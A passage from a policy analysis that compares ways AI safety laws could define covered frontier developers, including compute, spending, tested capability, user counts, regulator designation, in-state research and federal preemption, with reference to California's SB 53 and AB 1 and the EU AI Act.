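The law would cover any company above such a threshold, whatever the size of its models. A company could not avoid the law by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and regulators would not have to decide whether a teacher model's compute counts toward its student's total. The approach also suits risks that do not come from a single released model, such as poor security or careless use of AI inside the company.

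A spending test is designed to exempt small organizations, but critics can object that a small organization, such as the Chinese lab, can build a powerful model cheaply, especially by learning from others' work. Supporters can reply, as defenders of the compute threshold do, that new dangers usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. However, cheaper models reach similar abilities months later, which weakens the argument for both tests.

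Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, combines a spending test with a compute test. Some duties would apply to every frontier developer, and the strongest only to those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

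Based on available estimates, the lower threshold would bring in Nvidia and Mistral, and also Moonshot if it trained Kimi K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. V4-Pro is just below the threshold, and another 3 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would put it over, assuming AB 1 still counts later training. Many of Anthropic's smaller Claude models would probably exceed the threshold too. The models from the Allen Institute, Arcee and Prime Intellect would remain below it.

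A start-up with no revenue and a $600 million research budget has only basic duties today but would have the full set under AB 1's spending test. Unlike under the revenue test, DeepSeek's tier would not depend on the fees that Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund earned in a good year, and a start-up could not postpone the heavier duties by delaying December sales until January.

However, spending is harder to audit than revenue. Companies already track their research costs, but "frontier AI R&D" is not a standard accounting category. Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers at $500,000 each and rents 25 million chip-hours at $2 each. The total is exactly $100 million, so whether the lab is covered depends on whether one engineer was doing research or maintaining a product, and whether some of the chips were serving customers. AB 1 would need a precise definition, and someone with access to the company's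 books would have to check the result.

Accurate measurement would matter more under AB 1 than under SB 53 because AB 1 would impose heavier duties. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. A company just over AB 1's spending threshold would have a stronger incentive to avoid coverage by reclassifying a few million dollars of research than a company near SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has to avoid it by turning away sales.

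A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would limit the computing resources that frontier developers can use to make AI systems improve themselves, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The triggers would then help determine what a company may do, not only what it must disclose. This would rely heavily on compute thresholds, which even their defenders recommend only as a first filter.

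Governor Newsom's administration has proposed an even broader scope for some rules. Its November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, this would include the Chinese lab and every small start-up, regardless of compute or revenue. AB 1 follows many of the recommendations but applies only to frontier developers.

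AB 1 has strong support in Sacramento. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, Mowshowitz reports. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. The legislature begins its main session on January 4, 2027, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign any version it passes.

### Tested capability

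A capability trigger would cover a model that reaches a set score on tests of dangerous skills, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities or helping a novice make a pathogen. SB 1047's first drafts compared models by their general performance instead. Testing particular skills measures the danger the law is meant to address more directly. It would also treat the three hypothetical developers equally, because the developer of a cheap model that scored as high as the large lab's would have the same duties as the lab.

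A trigger based on a test score does poorly on one of the department's criteria, because a developer can't know a model's score before training it. The trigger therefore can't be used to determine who must protect a model or plan for its risks while it is being built. The score also depends on how the test is run. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will score about 30 percent with one attempt per task and 66 percent with three (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). With a threshold of 50 percent, the number of attempts would determine whether the law applied. A developer that ran its own tests could choose a method that gave a lower score.

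A state could meet these objections by setting a fixed test procedure and using the score only for duties that begin at or after release. It could also have independent testers run the tests. They could download the Chinese lab's open-weight model without that lab's cooperation, but they could test the large lab's unreleased model only if the lab gave them access.

A state would still have to decide who must take the test. Requiring it of every developer would burden students and hobbyists, so the state would probably need a low compute threshold as a first filter. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover the Chinese lab's model, but also the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The institute, a nonprofit, would have to test Olmo 3 but would have no further duties if the score was low.

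### Number of users

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in the US House in 2023, would have based coverage on use. It would have applied to providers of foundation models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs. All three hypothetical developers would exceed 30,000 users, but only the large lab would exceed the 45-million-user threshold that the European Union uses for online platforms.

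A user count measures how many people a faulty or biased model might affect. It is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because one user can be enough to carry out an attack. A lab's most powerful model may have no outside users before release, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to manage the risks of using such models internally.

The count is also unreliable for open-weight models. Counting only Zhipu's own customers would soon have missed nearly four-fifths of GLM 5.3 Flash's traffic on OpenRouter, and no one counts the people who run a model on their own machines. A law could require large hosting companies to report usage, but private copies would still go uncounted.

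Supporters of user thresholds have a better argument when a law has a different aim. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agree with the group that different policies need different tests of coverage, and give the example of algorithmic discrimination laws, which target a separate set of systems. A law could sensibly use a user threshold to decide who must study a chatbot's effects on its customers, but such a threshold would be a weak replacement for the compute test in a law about mass-casualty attacks.

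### Designation by a regulator

The European Union's compute threshold creates a presumption that developers can rebut, and the European Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Act lists the evidence the Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

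Like a capability trigger, designation could cover the Chinese lab because of what its model can do, without covering harmless models of similar size. But it would not require every developer above a low compute threshold to have its models tested. The European approach would also cover the start-up, regardless of its revenue. To rebut the presumption, the start-up would have to show that its model lacked dangerous abilities, and being small would not be enough.

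Designation makes it harder for developers to predict whether the law will cover them. A developer below the threshold might plan a release for months and then learn that it has new duties. Designation could also come too late for an open-weight model, because the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator that chooses individual companies may also face pressure to favor domestic firms or spare influential ones.

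The EU relies on the threshold for most cases and uses designation for the exceptions. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months. California would need a statute giving an agency the power to make designations, and would need to provide that agency with expert staff. The July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general adopt new general definitions, but not make decisions about named companies.

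### Research inside California

A ballot measure proposed in California for 2026 would have added the missing in-state trigger. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would have created a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies," defined as entities that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain scale thresholds.

That condition would give the state a firm basis for regulating the start-up and the large lab if they employ researchers in San Francisco. It would exclude the Chinese lab if all its researchers work in China, even if many Californians use its models. It might also encourage companies to move research out of the state, although relocating their best researchers would be costly. A test that also counted sales to Californians would remove that incentive and cover foreign sellers.

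### Federal definitions

Federal proposals also use different tests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use the same 10^26 compute threshold as the states but no revenue test. The start-up would have the same duties as the large lab, including taking part in a federal testing program before release, while the Chinese lab would have none. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, so it could cover a company that buys finished weights, unlike the state laws.

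President Trump's June 2026 executive order instead relies on classified tests, which combine a capability trigger with designation. California's department must consider comparable federal thresholds, but the classified process conflicts with three of the department's other criteria because developers can't predict the result, the method isn't simple for them to apply, and outsiders can't verify it. The instruction to align with federal definitions applies only to those in a law or regulation, and only where they fit SB 53's purposes, so the department has good grounds not to copy the order.

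SB 53 can also reduce duplicate reporting while keeping its own definitions. The Office of Emergency Services can recognize a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer could then meet the state's reporting requirement by declaring that it will follow the federal rule and doing so. SB 53 would still cover the same companies, and they would still have to meet its other requirements.

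### Preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws within its constitutional powers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December congressional leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. President Trump then issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force unless Congress or a court acts.

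On December 8, 2026, White reported that states were acting on AI safety while Congress still seemed unable to compromise on rules. Bonta's office was still monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53. Any bill pending in Congress will expire when the current term ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters of preemption will probably need a new bill.

The scope of a preemption clause could matter as much as the federal definition of a covered developer. If Congress imposed duties only on companies with more than $1 billion in research spending but barred states from regulating the safety of any AI model, the large lab would have federal duties instead of state ones. The start-up would lose its basic duties under SB 53 and gain no federal ones, and California could no longer lower its thresholds to reach the Chinese lab. A clause that preempted state rules only for developers covered by the federal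 law would leave states free to regulate the others.
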